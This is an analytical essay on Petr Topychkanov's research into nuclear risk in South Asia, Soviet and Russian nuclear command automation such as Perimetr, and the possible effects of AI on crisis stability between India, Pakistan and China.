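# Petr Topychkanov on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk

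## His career and his early work on nuclear weapons in South Asia

Petr Topychkanov is a Russian researcher who works on nuclear arms control and South Asian security. In 2019 and 2020 he wrote and edited several studies of how artificial intelligence might change the risk of nuclear war, when few people had examined that question for India and Pakistan. He was a historian of the region and had already studied its nuclear weapons for about ten years. Much of his later writing on AI draws on this earlier work, sometimes word for word.

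He received his doctorate from Moscow State University in 2009. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, lists Hindi and Urdu among his languages. From 2006 to 2017 he worked at its Russian branch, the Carnegie Moscow Center, in a programme on nuclear nonproliferation (keeping nuclear weapons from spreading). In 2009 he also took a post at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He joined its Center for International Security, which covers arms control and military questions, and from 2014 he also belonged to its group on information security.

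In 2018 he went to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, an independent body that has published data and analysis on armaments from open sources since 1966. By then, IMEMO and SIPRI had run a joint project on the Russian edition of SIPRI's yearbook for 25 years. Some of his work in Stockholm dealt with US and Russian arms control rather than Asia or computers. *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, which he wrote with Kile and Davis, covers the year in which the United States threatened to leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

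He is now an associate senior researcher at SIPRI and also holds a post at IMEMO, though sources differ on which one. In May 2025, the PIR Center, a Moscow institute for nonproliferation research, listed him as a senior researcher at IMEMO's Center for International Security. One version of SIPRI's undated biography gives the same post, while a newer version lists him as head of IMEMO's Section for New Challenges in South and Southeast Asia.

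### Deterrence and stability

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect unbearable retaliation. It works only if some weapons survive to retaliate with, so it depends on a country's second-strike capability, which is what the country can still fire after a nuclear attack, rather than on its whole arsenal. A counterforce strike tries to remove that capability by targeting the adversary's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The country under attack depends on its early warning (the satellites, radars and computers that detect incoming missiles) and its nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons or prevent it). If these fail, the country may lose its forces before it can fire them, or may fire them in response to an attack that is not happening.

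"Strategic stability" can mean, broadly, that nuclear-armed countries are confident that no adversary can undermine their deterrent or, more narrowly, that no side has a reason to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union used the narrow definition in a joint statement in June 1990. Alexey Arbatov, who chaired the Carnegie programme where Topychkanov worked, discusses that statement in IMEMO's *Russia* (2018), the institute's supplement to the SIPRI yearbook. One of its principles was to put fewer warheads on each missile, which reduces the advantage of striking first. If each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile, an attacker can destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles by firing 20 of its own. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles but has only 100.

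Officials have since broadened the term "strategic stability" so much that it is hard to say what it excludes. According to Topychkanov, it now covers terrorism, organised crime and even climate change.

India and Pakistan both profess credible minimum deterrence, a policy of holding only as many nuclear weapons as it takes to deter an attack. India and China, but not Pakistan, have promised not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first, a policy called no first use. However, India reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a chemical or biological attack.

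India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974. In May 1998 it tested five devices, and Pakistan responded with six. By then the two countries, which both claim Kashmir, had fought three wars since independence in 1947, and they fought again in 1999. India also lost a war to China in 1962, and the two still dispute their border.

In his chapter on China, India and Pakistan in the IMEMO volume, Topychkanov wrote that a ballistic missile launched from the Pakistani air base at Sargodha would reach New Delhi in roughly eight minutes, Mumbai in eleven and the naval base at Thiruvananthapuram, near India's southern tip, in thirteen. In an attack on New Delhi, India would have to detect the launch, check that it was real, reach the prime minister and make a decision within those eight minutes. Estimated flight times for the Chinese DF-21 missile range from ten to twenty minutes.

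### The war that nobody intends

Topychkanov set out his main argument about the region in a Carnegie working paper, *Nuclear Weapons and Strategic Security in South Asia* (2011), after a research trip to India and Pakistan. He thought a deliberate large-scale war was unlikely because neither government wanted to start a conflict that could end in a nuclear exchange. He found that "nuclear optimists" and "nuclear pessimists" among the specialists agreed on this but disagreed about the risk of an unintended war.

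The pessimists point to repeated confrontations between India and Pakistan, and to control and warning systems that were still underdeveloped. The optimists answer that the arsenals are dormant in peacetime. Both countries keep warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them, and would need anything from a couple of hours to several weeks to get ready to retaliate. That gives a false alarm time to come to light. (Topychkanov thought separate storage also made it technically unlikely that terrorists could get hold of a usable Pakistani weapon.)

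His argument is reasonable, but it relies too heavily on the word "deliberate". His evidence is that specialists agree about what leaders want, and he cites a 2010 book in which Sumit Ganguly and Paul Kapur debate the question. That agreement doesn't show what leaders would do halfway through a losing war. He describes Pakistan's deterrent as meant to prevent a critical war fought with conventional as well as nuclear weapons. A Pakistani order to use nuclear weapons against an advancing Indian army would be deliberate, even if both governments had entered the war without intending to.

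The hours and weeks that the optimists counted on as a safety margin also depend on peace, as Topychkanov wrote in the later IMEMO chapter. In a crisis, both sides may bring their forces to higher readiness, and that margin disappears. In that situation, he worried most about dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. All of Pakistan's missiles are dual-capable. Each country had reportedly decided to put only conventional warheads on certain short-range types, but no agreement lets the other side rely on this. Nobody can identify a missile's warhead in flight, so one country could launch a conventional missile and the other could mistake it for a nuclear one and reply with nuclear weapons. This could happen even if leaders were rational and radars worked, and it is the most concrete route to unintended war in his early work.

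He was sceptical of the declared doctrines too. India wants a credible minimum deterrent, which requires forces that can survive an attack, robust command, good intelligence and early warning, trained units and the will to use nuclear weapons. He asked how India could keep improving all this and still call the result a minimum. He also reported that many experts doubted India's no-first-use promise, because India lacked an assured second strike and was building missile defences. The worry is that a country unsure whether its weapons would survive an attack has a motive to use them early, and that defences look most useful to a country that expects only weakened retaliation. Pakistan sets no fixed number for its minimum and adjusts it to what India can pre-empt or intercept.

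India and Pakistan were roughly level in warheads in 2011. According to estimates Topychkanov collected, India had enough weapons-grade plutonium for 75 to 110 warheads, and Pakistan had enough plutonium and uranium for about 60 to 130. India was far stronger in conventional forces, and its military budget in 2010 was nearly seven times Pakistan's. Pakistan relies on its nuclear weapons in large part because of this conventional gap, which an agreement about warheads would not close.

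### Three countries and no verified agreements

India and Pakistan have agreed on several confidence-building measures to lower the risk of misreading each other. Under a 1988 agreement, they exchange lists of nuclear installations every January and promise not to attack them. In 2005 they agreed to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, and in 2007 to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents. For a decade, Topychkanov complained that none of these measures has any means of verification. The Composite Dialogue, which began in 2004, might have added some, but India froze the talks in 2008 after the terrorist attack on Mumbai.

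Limits on the arsenals were even less likely. Pakistan would have liked an agreement with India, but India cared more about China's weapons than Pakistan's, and China had no interest in exchanging data with India. Officials and experts in both South Asian countries also told Topychkanov that they did not need arms control, because each side more or less knew what the other could build and neither wanted an arms race. But in his introduction to SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), he reported that both countries were enlarging their stockpiles and developing cruise missiles and submarines armed with nuclear missiles.

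The IMEMO chapter describes China as central to the problem as India sees it. Krishnaswamy Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, argued that the Chinese and Pakistani threats to India in the 1980s were a single threat from China, which was passing nuclear weapons technology to Pakistan. Pakistan and China deny such cooperation and do not describe relations among the three countries as a triangle. Topychkanov thought there was plenty of evidence of the nuclear cooperation, but he had firmer figures for conventional weapons. China supplied about 41 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports between 1950 and 2017. He considered a joint Chinese and Pakistani nuclear attack on India unlikely, and expected Pakistan to try to stay out of a war between China and India.

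China and India both promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so if both kept their word, neither would ever attack the other with them. Both nevertheless work hard on their ability to retaliate, and Topychkanov inferred that neither fully believes the other's promise. It could also be ordinary prudence, since such a promise is easy to break. He placed his hopes for dialogue among China, India and Pakistan in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body led by China and Russia, which India and Pakistan joined in 2017. He called it the only effective platform for such dialogue, while admitting that it does not exist to settle territorial disputes. India and Pakistan still fought in May 2025, when both were members.

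Indian and Pakistani specialists often told Topychkanov that their case was too unusual for lessons from elsewhere. In *Does a Special Case of South Asia Really Exist?* (2013), a short commentary written after a conference in Brussels, he partly agreed. The two countries do stand apart because of Kashmir, cross-border terrorism and their position outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But they invented neither deterrence nor ambiguity about their intentions. Other countries had already learned how destabilising short-range nuclear missiles are, and had also refused inspections because they said the political moment was wrong. He concluded that India and Pakistan are special "rather as states than as nuclear-weapons states". Moscow and Washington began to negotiate verified limits after several frightening crises, and he asked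 whether India and Pakistan needed a more dangerous crisis of their own before they would do the same.

The commentary is persuasive about the excuses but less so about the remedy. The Cold War agreements he had in mind were mostly between two powers with comparable forces. But his own work describes three powers, one of which won't negotiate, and an imbalance in conventional forces that gives the weaker side a reason to keep its intentions vague.

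### What Moscow and Washington could do about it

Topychkanov (2025), in *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia*, describes how the Soviet Union, and later Russia, worked with the United States to try to restrain the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes. The chapter first appeared in 2021, and the PIR Center drew attention to it again on 29 May 2025 because of that spring's crisis.

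According to Hungarian diplomatic records, the Soviet Union knew in advance about India's 1974 nuclear explosion and pressed India hard not to go ahead. An American document from the same year doesn't mention this foreknowledge, but it confirms that the Soviets had lobbied India, without success, to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Moscow publicly accepted the description of the explosion as "peaceful", while an American diplomat told India's foreign secretary that the United States saw no way to distinguish a peaceful explosion from a military one. Despite this public difference, Soviet and American officials consulted often about safeguards and export controls, and they continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, reportedly told close associates in the early 1980s that nonproliferation was the only "silk thread" still connecting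 the superpowers.

In 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev issued a joint statement on nonproliferation that named South Asia among the regions of concern. In the mid-1990s Russia cancelled a deal to supply cryogenic rocket engines for India's space launchers, after the United States sanctioned the Russian space company Glavkosmos and offered some political and economic inducements. The Russian parliament and space industry objected. India and Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Topychkanov judged that only the American and Japanese sanctions had material significance among the penalties that followed.

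Votes at the United Nations show the limits of cooperation between Moscow and Washington. From 1977 the United States supported Pakistan's resolutions for a nuclear-free zone in South Asia, while Moscow, India's partner, abstained until the Soviet Union collapsed. Topychkanov wrote that India and Pakistan both exploited such disagreements to escape pressure. He still thought the dialogue between Moscow and Washington was worth keeping, but his evidence suggests that it did more for their own relations than to stop any country in South Asia from building a bomb.

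He saw the 2008 American nuclear deal with India as another case of outsiders getting little. The United States opened civilian nuclear trade with India and hoped that in return India would sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and stop making material for bombs, but India did neither. India did agree to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under inspection, on easier terms than usual. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2010), he said he did not support such deals with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but thought they might help draw India and Pakistan into talks. In his working paper, he called for the benefits to depend on treaty commitments and safeguards.

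### Smaller wars, or safer ones to start

While at SIPRI, Topychkanov argued in a podcast episode, *Has the Spread of Nuclear Weapons Added to Global Stability?*, that nuclear weapons had made conventional war in South Asia less intense. The well-known objection is the stability–instability paradox: if each side trusts the other not to let a conflict go nuclear, a raid, a proxy attack or a small war becomes less risky to start.

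Michael Krepon, an American analyst who co-edited a 2001 study of the stability-instability paradox in South Asia, held the more pessimistic view for years. Arms Control Wonk's *India and Pakistan*, a collection of blog posts mostly by him, describes deterrence that does not stabilise, recurring crises and growing arsenals. Topychkanov cited Krepon's study in 2011 when he wrote that India and Pakistan seemed to have entered a "stability-instability situation", and he gave the 1999 fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, as proof that nuclear weapons had not prevented conflict.

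The two positions are compatible, since one is about how big wars get and the other about how often they start. Kargil fits both, because it came a year after the tests and stayed limited. It is harder to show that nuclear weapons kept the wars limited. The 1971 war split Pakistan in two, and there has been no war on that scale since, but 27 of those years came before the 1998 tests. Topychkanov dates "recessed deterrence", in which both countries stood at the nuclear threshold without deploying weapons, to the 1980s, so it covers only part of that period. With so few wars to compare, his claim is little more than plausible.

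Both governments have also tried to escape the paradox, which makes past restraint a poor guide to future behaviour. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, India was reportedly considering Cold Start, a doctrine of quick, limited conventional retaliation. George Perkovich, a Carnegie colleague who moderated the 2010 talk, warned that Pakistan might respond to such an attack by relying on its nuclear arsenal. A Pakistani government representative told Topychkanov the same year that Pakistan's plans included strikes on Indian forces, even on Pakistani soil if India invaded. Topychkanov cited this as a reason for developing short-range missiles such as the Nasr, which has a range of 60 kilometres. India wants to be able to punish Pakistan without crossing the nuclear threshold, and Pakistan lowers that threshold to prevent it from doing so. Senior experts at Indian think tanks told Topychkanov that every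 terrorist attack linked to Pakistan lowers the threshold a little more.

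## Automation in Soviet and Russian nuclear forces: the 2019 essay

In May 2019 Topychkanov, who had been writing about South Asia, published an essay on his own country, "Autonomy in Russian nuclear forces". It is a chapter in SIPRI's *The impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk*, the first volume of a project that later produced one on South Asia. He argues that Moscow used automation widely in missile defence, early warning and command, but always kept a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to approve a critical action before a machine could complete it.

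The essay covers little AI. Nearly all the systems it describes follow fixed rules, which makes them automated rather than autonomous. Because these systems are secret, Topychkanov worked from histories, interviews and newspaper articles. Pavel Podvig had the same problem in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), where he found almost no documents on Soviet accidents and relied mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

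### Computers for missile defence

By the 1950s it was clear that people were too slow to intercept a ballistic missile. In a report from the early 1970s, General Ivan Anureev, a consultant to the Soviet General Staff, described what computers did in missile defence. They compared many radar observations to remove random errors, then used the angles and range to a target to calculate its altitude, direction, speed and time of arrival. They also turned operators' commands into instructions for the radars, and could determine the order in which to hit the objects in a group within microseconds.

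A person cannot approve a decision made in microseconds. Someone may still have had to authorise the defence to open fire, but Topychkanov doesn't say who, even though the systems he covers include nuclear-armed interceptors. His thesis is easier to defend if it applies only to the decision to launch a nuclear attack.

This work drove Soviet computer science from the early 1960s. Topychkanov reports an estimate that, up to the early 1970s, research on missile defence and early warning cost more than the Soviet missile and space programmes combined. He takes this surprising estimate from a single history of Soviet computing.

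The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually allowed each side to defend only one region, and the Soviet Union chose Moscow. To deter a first strike on the rest of the country, it needed a second-strike capability, so it spent more on offensive missiles, early warning and command systems. Missiles that survived a strike would be useless if nobody could order them to fire, so in 1974 the government began work on Perimetr, a system for delivering that order even if the leaders were dead or cut off.

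### Launching on warning or waiting for the explosions

According to Topychkanov, the Soviet leadership doubted that its arsenal would survive a massive American counterforce strike, so its main principle until the end of the Cold War was launch on warning, which means firing after an attack is detected but before it lands. A network planned in 1972 automatically combined data from radars and satellites, and in combat its operators would have had almost no time to double-check the result. The network never reached its planned capacity and raised many false alarms, and commanders didn't fully trust it. After the Soviet collapse it deteriorated further, and launch on warning lost its central place in Russian plans.

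Podvig disagrees about the Soviet period. He writes that the government considered launch on warning around the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time to decide. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch during an attack, but the launch would come only after the first nuclear explosions on its soil.

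Podvig is more convincing here, because he explains the procedure and the reasons for it, while Topychkanov cites one book. Present-day Russia is harder to judge. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning together, which implies that both countries had the option. Russia's published doctrice has allowed for launch on warning since 2020, though Podvig suspects this may be partly to keep an attacker guessing.

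The dispute affects the essay's thesis because Topychkanov's version of the history makes the human role look weaker than Podvig's does. Under launch on warning, Soviet leaders would have had minutes to approve a conclusion reached by computers. If they waited for explosions, they would have had evidence that could not have come from a fault in the warning system.

### How Perimetr works

Perimetr entered service in 1985, or in 1986 according to a Russian defence ministry page cited by Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Western writers call it Dead Hand, a name Topychkanov avoids because he found no support for it in Russian sources. He describes the sequence as follows:

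1. A person puts the system on alert, or it goes on alert automatically when sensors confirm a nuclear attack.
2. It sends a yes-or-no request to the General Staff, which puts the question to the president if he is alive and reachable.
3. If there is no answer, the request goes to the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal called Cheget, and then to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles.
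4. If nobody answers at all, Perimetr starts the retaliation. Command rockets fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the surviving missiles.

Authorised commanders can see every change of status and cancel it at any stage.

Topychkanov gives no source for the sequence as a whole, and other accounts differ on how it starts. In Podvig's account, nobody can transmit a launch order until the leadership has issued a "preliminary command", which physically enables the communication channels. A reserve command post may then order a launch on its own only if it detects nuclear explosions on the country's territory and has lost contact with the leadership. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped design the Soviet command system, gave the same three conditions in a 2003 book and added that the system could not prepare a launch order without its crew. (A reader quotes the passage in a comment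 below Ryabikhin's report, which itself repeats an unconfirmed story that Perimetr runs on AI software.) In Topychkanov's version, faulty sensors could start the process on an ordinary day, whereas Podvig and Yarynich describe a process that starts only when the leaders already believe that an attack may be coming.

Perimetr is hard to reconcile with the word "never". By Topychkanov's own account, the last step needs nobody's approval and goes ahead if no one responds. People can veto it, which is a weaker form of control than being in the loop. He partly concedes this when he writes that human control remains the basis of Perimetr "while at the same time allowing for fully automated operation".

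Soviet practice is the best defence of his thesis. In the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a crisis, after warning the adversary. Soviet documents that Podvig cites show that the idea had too little support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. "Never" therefore seems right about Soviet practice, even if the design allowed otherwise.

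Topychkanov also writes that Russia froze Perimetr in 1995, and that the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational again. Ryabikhin, apparently referring to the same interview, reports that the commander said it was still on duty. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, argues that Russia never deactivated it. He relies partly on a poster showing the history of the military unit that runs a Perimetr command bunker. This is better evidence than the 2010 newspaper article Topychkanov relies on for the freeze, although the bunker could have stayed open while the command rockets were out of service.

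### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that five missiles were flying from the United States towards the Soviet Union. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of its command centre. His job was to interpret the data and report to his superiors, and he had no power to launch anything. He later said that the designers had built the main computer so that nobody could interfere with it. He and his team made what checks they could but were still not certain. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, reportedly on gut instinct, and it later emerged that no other warning source had supported the alert.

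Topychkanov points out that Oko was one of several sources of information, and he doesn't claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. But he concludes that the risk of a wrong human order based on a false alarm was high at the time.

Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had probably already reached the General Staff automatically, and the most that the leaders would have done was issue the preliminary command. He also credits Petrov with better reasons than instinct. The visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch, a surprise attack seemed unlikely, and a real one would have involved far more missiles. Petrov also knew that the system was new and made mistakes. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. (Podvig counts seven working satellites at the time, where Topychkanov describes a system of two.)

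According to Ryabikhin, the designers later removed the visual channel that the operator had used to check warnings. They argued that highly qualified people had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and could be swayed by emotion. The threat level now rises automatically, and the operator can only use a separate channel to argue that the alarm is an error. An officer in Petrov's position would still be involved, but would have less information for judging whether an alarm was real.

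### What a human in the loop guarantees

A person who has only a few minutes and the machine's data to make a decision may simply approve what the machine shows. Topychkanov's thesis could be true of a command system full of such people and still offer little comfort. In the next chapter of SIPRI's volume, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz describes one reason people might defer to the machine. Under automation bias, they stop questioning an algorithm because it has been right so often, and Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would report an attack.

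*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) shows that even a simple machine can have this effect. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 47-cent chip inserted stray 2s into messages from the American air defence headquarters to other command centres. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Staff had access to satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but they still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Ending the alert took 33 minutes. The fault came back three days later, and the crews started their engines again. Podvig blames checklists that did not allow an officer to say that the display was behaving strangely and should be ignored.

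The best reply is that people stopped these alarms before anyone did anything irreversible, and they have done so in Russia too. In the mid-1970s, about thirty Soviet missile command centres received an order to go on alert because of a malfunction. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. If the procedure had been fully automatic, all of them would have gone on alert.

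But those officers were sceptical partly because their equipment was bad and they expected it to malfunction. Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet systems among the factors that reduced the danger. Machine learning could reduce the number of false alarms, according to the chapter on American forces in SIPRI's volume, but it could also make operators less suspicious of those that remain. If a new system raised a tenth as many false alarms, but operators believed one in five instead of one in a hundred, they would believe twice as many false alarms as before. The real rates are unknown, so nobody can say which effect would be larger. Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating is a stronger safeguard than requiring an officer's approval, provided that a country trusts its forces to survive them.

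### Stefanovich and the evidence up to 2026

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the same IMEMO centre as Topychkanov, raised a similar worry in his chapter of SIPRI's 2020 volume. He wrote that people would remain in the decision cycle but would act on data that came only from machines, so AI "thinking" might replace human analysis without anyone intending it.

He had more to say about AI than Topychkanov did. He expected it to help assess incoming attacks, optimise strike plans, guide warheads and make decoys behave like real warheads. He also wrote that the Strategic Rocket Forces already used elements of AI to support decisions in the field. His two detailed examples are much more modest. One is a 2015 proposal for automating supplies to mobile missile units, and the other is a 2018 neural network for predicting how long equipment will last, which its developers tested on non-military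 equipment.

Topychkanov and Stefanovich drew nearly opposite conclusions about Perimetr, citing the same interview. In November 2018 Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said Perimetr was working but would become ineffective if the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and deployed such missiles in Europe, because too few Russian weapons would survive a first strike. Topychkanov inferred that Russia might turn to limited pre-emptive strikes, which would make Perimetr less important and autonomous weapons more important. His example was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would be hard to control in combat without giving away its position. Stefanovich thought American missiles in Europe might instead lead Russia to delegate launch authority to Perimetr in advance.

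Topychkanov supported his forecast with warhead numbers. The Soviet Union had 39,197 in 1985, while Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, and he thought too few would survive an attack for mass retaliation. But deterrence may not require mass retaliation. Under the assumptions in a Soviet document cited by Podvig, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

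The United States left the treaty in August 2019, but there is no sign that Russia has lost interest in retaliation. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes a large upgrade of the Urals command bunker whose history Podvig examined. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the bunker and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. The scale of these purchases suggests that the system is not declining in importance.

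Viktor Khalin, a retired general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the system can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, takes this to mean that Russia can now do without the final human decision once the system is active in the relevant mode. Podvig replies that the capability existed in the 1980s. He also doubts that it matters much whether an officer turns a key on seeing a red light or the signal goes straight to the circuit. He worries more about the earlier stage, when computers assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

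Neither Khalin's statement nor the building work is evidence of machine learning. In 2026, public knowledge of AI in Russian nuclear forces still seems to consist mainly of what Stefanovich had in 2020: research papers, official statements of intent and inferences from what the technology can do.

Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, called American efforts to promote "meaningful human control" over AI in nuclear command "rather cynical", because the United States wants to use AI there too. His complaint has some force, because he had already warned in 2020 about the arrangement an American official might cite in defence, in which AI processes the data and a person makes the decision. He proposed that countries be more open about how operators use decision-support systems, including those in early warning. However, he names only American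 and Israeli AI systems and does not describe how Russian operators use theirs.

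## How AI could change a crisis between India, Pakistan and China: the 2020 volume

Topychkanov returned to the subject of South Asia in April 2020 as editor of the volume that contained Stefanovich's chapter. It was the last of SIPRI's three regional studies of AI and nuclear risk, after one on Europe and North America and one on East Asia. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded the project. The eight essays grew out of a workshop held in Colombo, Sri Lanka, on 25–26 February 2019, during a crisis between India and Pakistan. The crisis followed an attack on 14 February at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and before the end of the month both countries had used combat aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons.

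Two of the authors were Indian and one was Pakistani. None was Chinese, although Topychkanov treats China as one of the region's three nuclear powers.

Topychkanov expected some readers to find the subject premature. In response, he cited a 1988 speech in which an Indian minister warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that nuclear command systems were "in danger of becoming increasingly automated". The speech shows that India had long worried about the problem, but not that anyone in the region had automated anything.

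### Modest programmes and large fears

Topychkanov judged that India's progress with military AI was modest and that Pakistan's was even harder to see. India's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a government defence laboratory, had worked on AI for strategic systems for at least two decades, but neither Indian author named any of its products as directly linked to nuclear forces.

Kritika Roy, a defence analyst in New Delhi, thought it would take many years, and probably another revolution in AI, before India built machine learning into its most critical systems. She argued that AI was still unreliable and that India buys new weapons slowly and cautiously. She also worried about what happens when automatic systems react to each other, as in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs interacted in ways that nobody had planned and US shares lost an estimated $1 trillion.

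Saima Aman Sial, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, explained why Pakistan might react strongly to Indian AI it can't observe. Pakistan protects its nuclear weapons by hiding and moving them. If AI helps India find the launchers and hit them with accurate conventional missiles, Pakistan will want better defences, more mobile launchers or forces that can fire sooner. Governments keep this technology secret, so Pakistan would have to act on what it believes India has. Sial expected Pakistan's political leaders to keep the launch decision for themselves.

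She reported less about Pakistan's own AI. On visits to the headquarters that manages the arsenal, she had seen face recognition and retina scans at the doors. She also mentioned a "fully automated" system that lets leaders monitor nuclear forces around the clock. A monitoring system is very different from one that can fire weapons, and Topychkanov could not establish who had built this one or how much AI it contained.

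Maaike Verbruggen, a doctoral researcher in Brussels, argued that AI in conventional weapons may matter as much as AI in nuclear ones. Software that sifts sonar and satellite data makes submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. More precise conventional weapons could destroy hardened launchers that previously only nuclear weapons could destroy. Both changes strengthen the motive to use nuclear weapons early. Her examples came mostly from the United States and Europe, but some Chinese researchers shared the concern. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey from February 2026, summarises a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to that report, AI could do harm merely by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible.

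### The old wagon

In his own essay, "New horses for an old wagon?", Topychkanov considers whether AI changes anything fundamental about stability in the region. He starts with six elements of Cold War stability from a 2009 paper by J. A. Russell and looks for them in South Asia.

The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted that the other could destroy it and that their forces were roughly equal. Topychkanov found a similar acceptance in India and Pakistan. But the superpowers negotiated limits on their weapons, which India and Pakistan have never done. Each superpower could also retaliate after any first strike, while India still lacked effective submarine-launched missiles.

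The superpowers also had crisis communications and confidence-building measures, and South Asia does slightly better on these. India and Pakistan have agreements on nuclear installations, missile tests and accidents. They also have a hotline between their directors of military operations, which they agreed in 2005 to move to a fibre-optic link.

The sixth element was the superpowers' acceptance that competition, conflict and rivalry could all be part of their relationship. Topychkanov doesn't come back to it, which is a pity, because it may be where South Asia differs most. Moscow and Washington kept consulting about nonproliferation after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but India froze its dialogue with Pakistan after the Mumbai attack.

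### Five steps to nuclear war

Topychkanov discusses AI only in the last three of the essay's seven pages. He takes an escalation ladder from Jones's 2011 study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and suggests what AI might do at each step.

| Step | What the countries do | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and rivalry | Manoeuvre and send military signals | Help leaders assess the adversary through autonomous surveillance. Autonomous dual-capable weapons can also serve as signals |
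| "Hot" warfare | Carry out covert operations or surgical strikes | Support covert operations with surveillance, and fly combat drones that play a key role in attacks |
| Conventional war | Mobilise forces and declare a precautionary nuclear alert | Continue the same work, while both sides rely more on nuclear early warning and command |
| Major conventional war | Mobilise completely, bomb military targets and declare a full nuclear alert | Same as in conventional war |
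| Nuclear use | Anything from a demonstration shot to all-out strikes on cities | Run early warning, missile defence, nuclear command and the autonomous parts of the arsenal |

Topychkanov thought AI would mostly play a supporting role, because all three countries were at an early stage with it. He did not expect fully automated nuclear command to play a decisive role in the foreseeable future. He also warned that a real crisis might not follow the steps in order. In earlier crises, nuclear threats had come at or before the second step, and some experts feared that short-range nuclear weapons would be used near the start of a war.

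The ladder is more useful as a list of the equipment in use at each step than as an explanation of how a crisis escalates. The risk of nuclear war depends on whether AI makes the next step more likely, and for most steps Topychkanov doesn't say. For example, better surveillance during a stand-off could reassure Indian leaders that Pakistan isn't about to attack, or it could show them a tempting target.

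### False alarms and ambiguous drones

He is more specific about two dangers he considered more immediate, one of which is false alarms. The region's autonomous surveillance, early-warning and missile-defence systems were immature and its countries are very close together, so commanders might mistake a faulty report for a real attack and respond with a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

Topychkanov gives no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate why most alarms could be false even with a reliable warning system. Suppose a system never misses an attack and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day, or about one false alarm every 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. Over a million days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

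If the daily chance of an attack rose to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, about ten out of eleven alarms from the same system would be real, and officers would have good reason to believe them. But a crisis also brings more aircraft, drones and jamming. If that made false alarms ten times as common, only about half of all alarms would be real, and officers would have a few minutes to work out whether an alarm was real.

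Storing warheads and missiles separately would still limit the danger in peacetime. Topychkanov mentions this practice earlier in the essay but doesn't connect it to his warning about sensors.

He also warns of a surprise attack, or the fear of one. If China, India or Pakistan deployed a dual-capable autonomous drone or underwater vehicle, the others might think a nuclear attack was coming. This extends his earlier worry about dual-capable missiles. A missile arrives within minutes, but a drone might patrol for hours, which would give governments more time to contact each other but also more time to panic.

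In the volume's concluding chapter, Topychkanov applied a similar argument to disputed borders. Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, had proposed guarding them with armed robotic sentinels. Topychkanov agreed that the robots would reduce the risk to Indian troops but thought the other side might see them as preparation for an attack.

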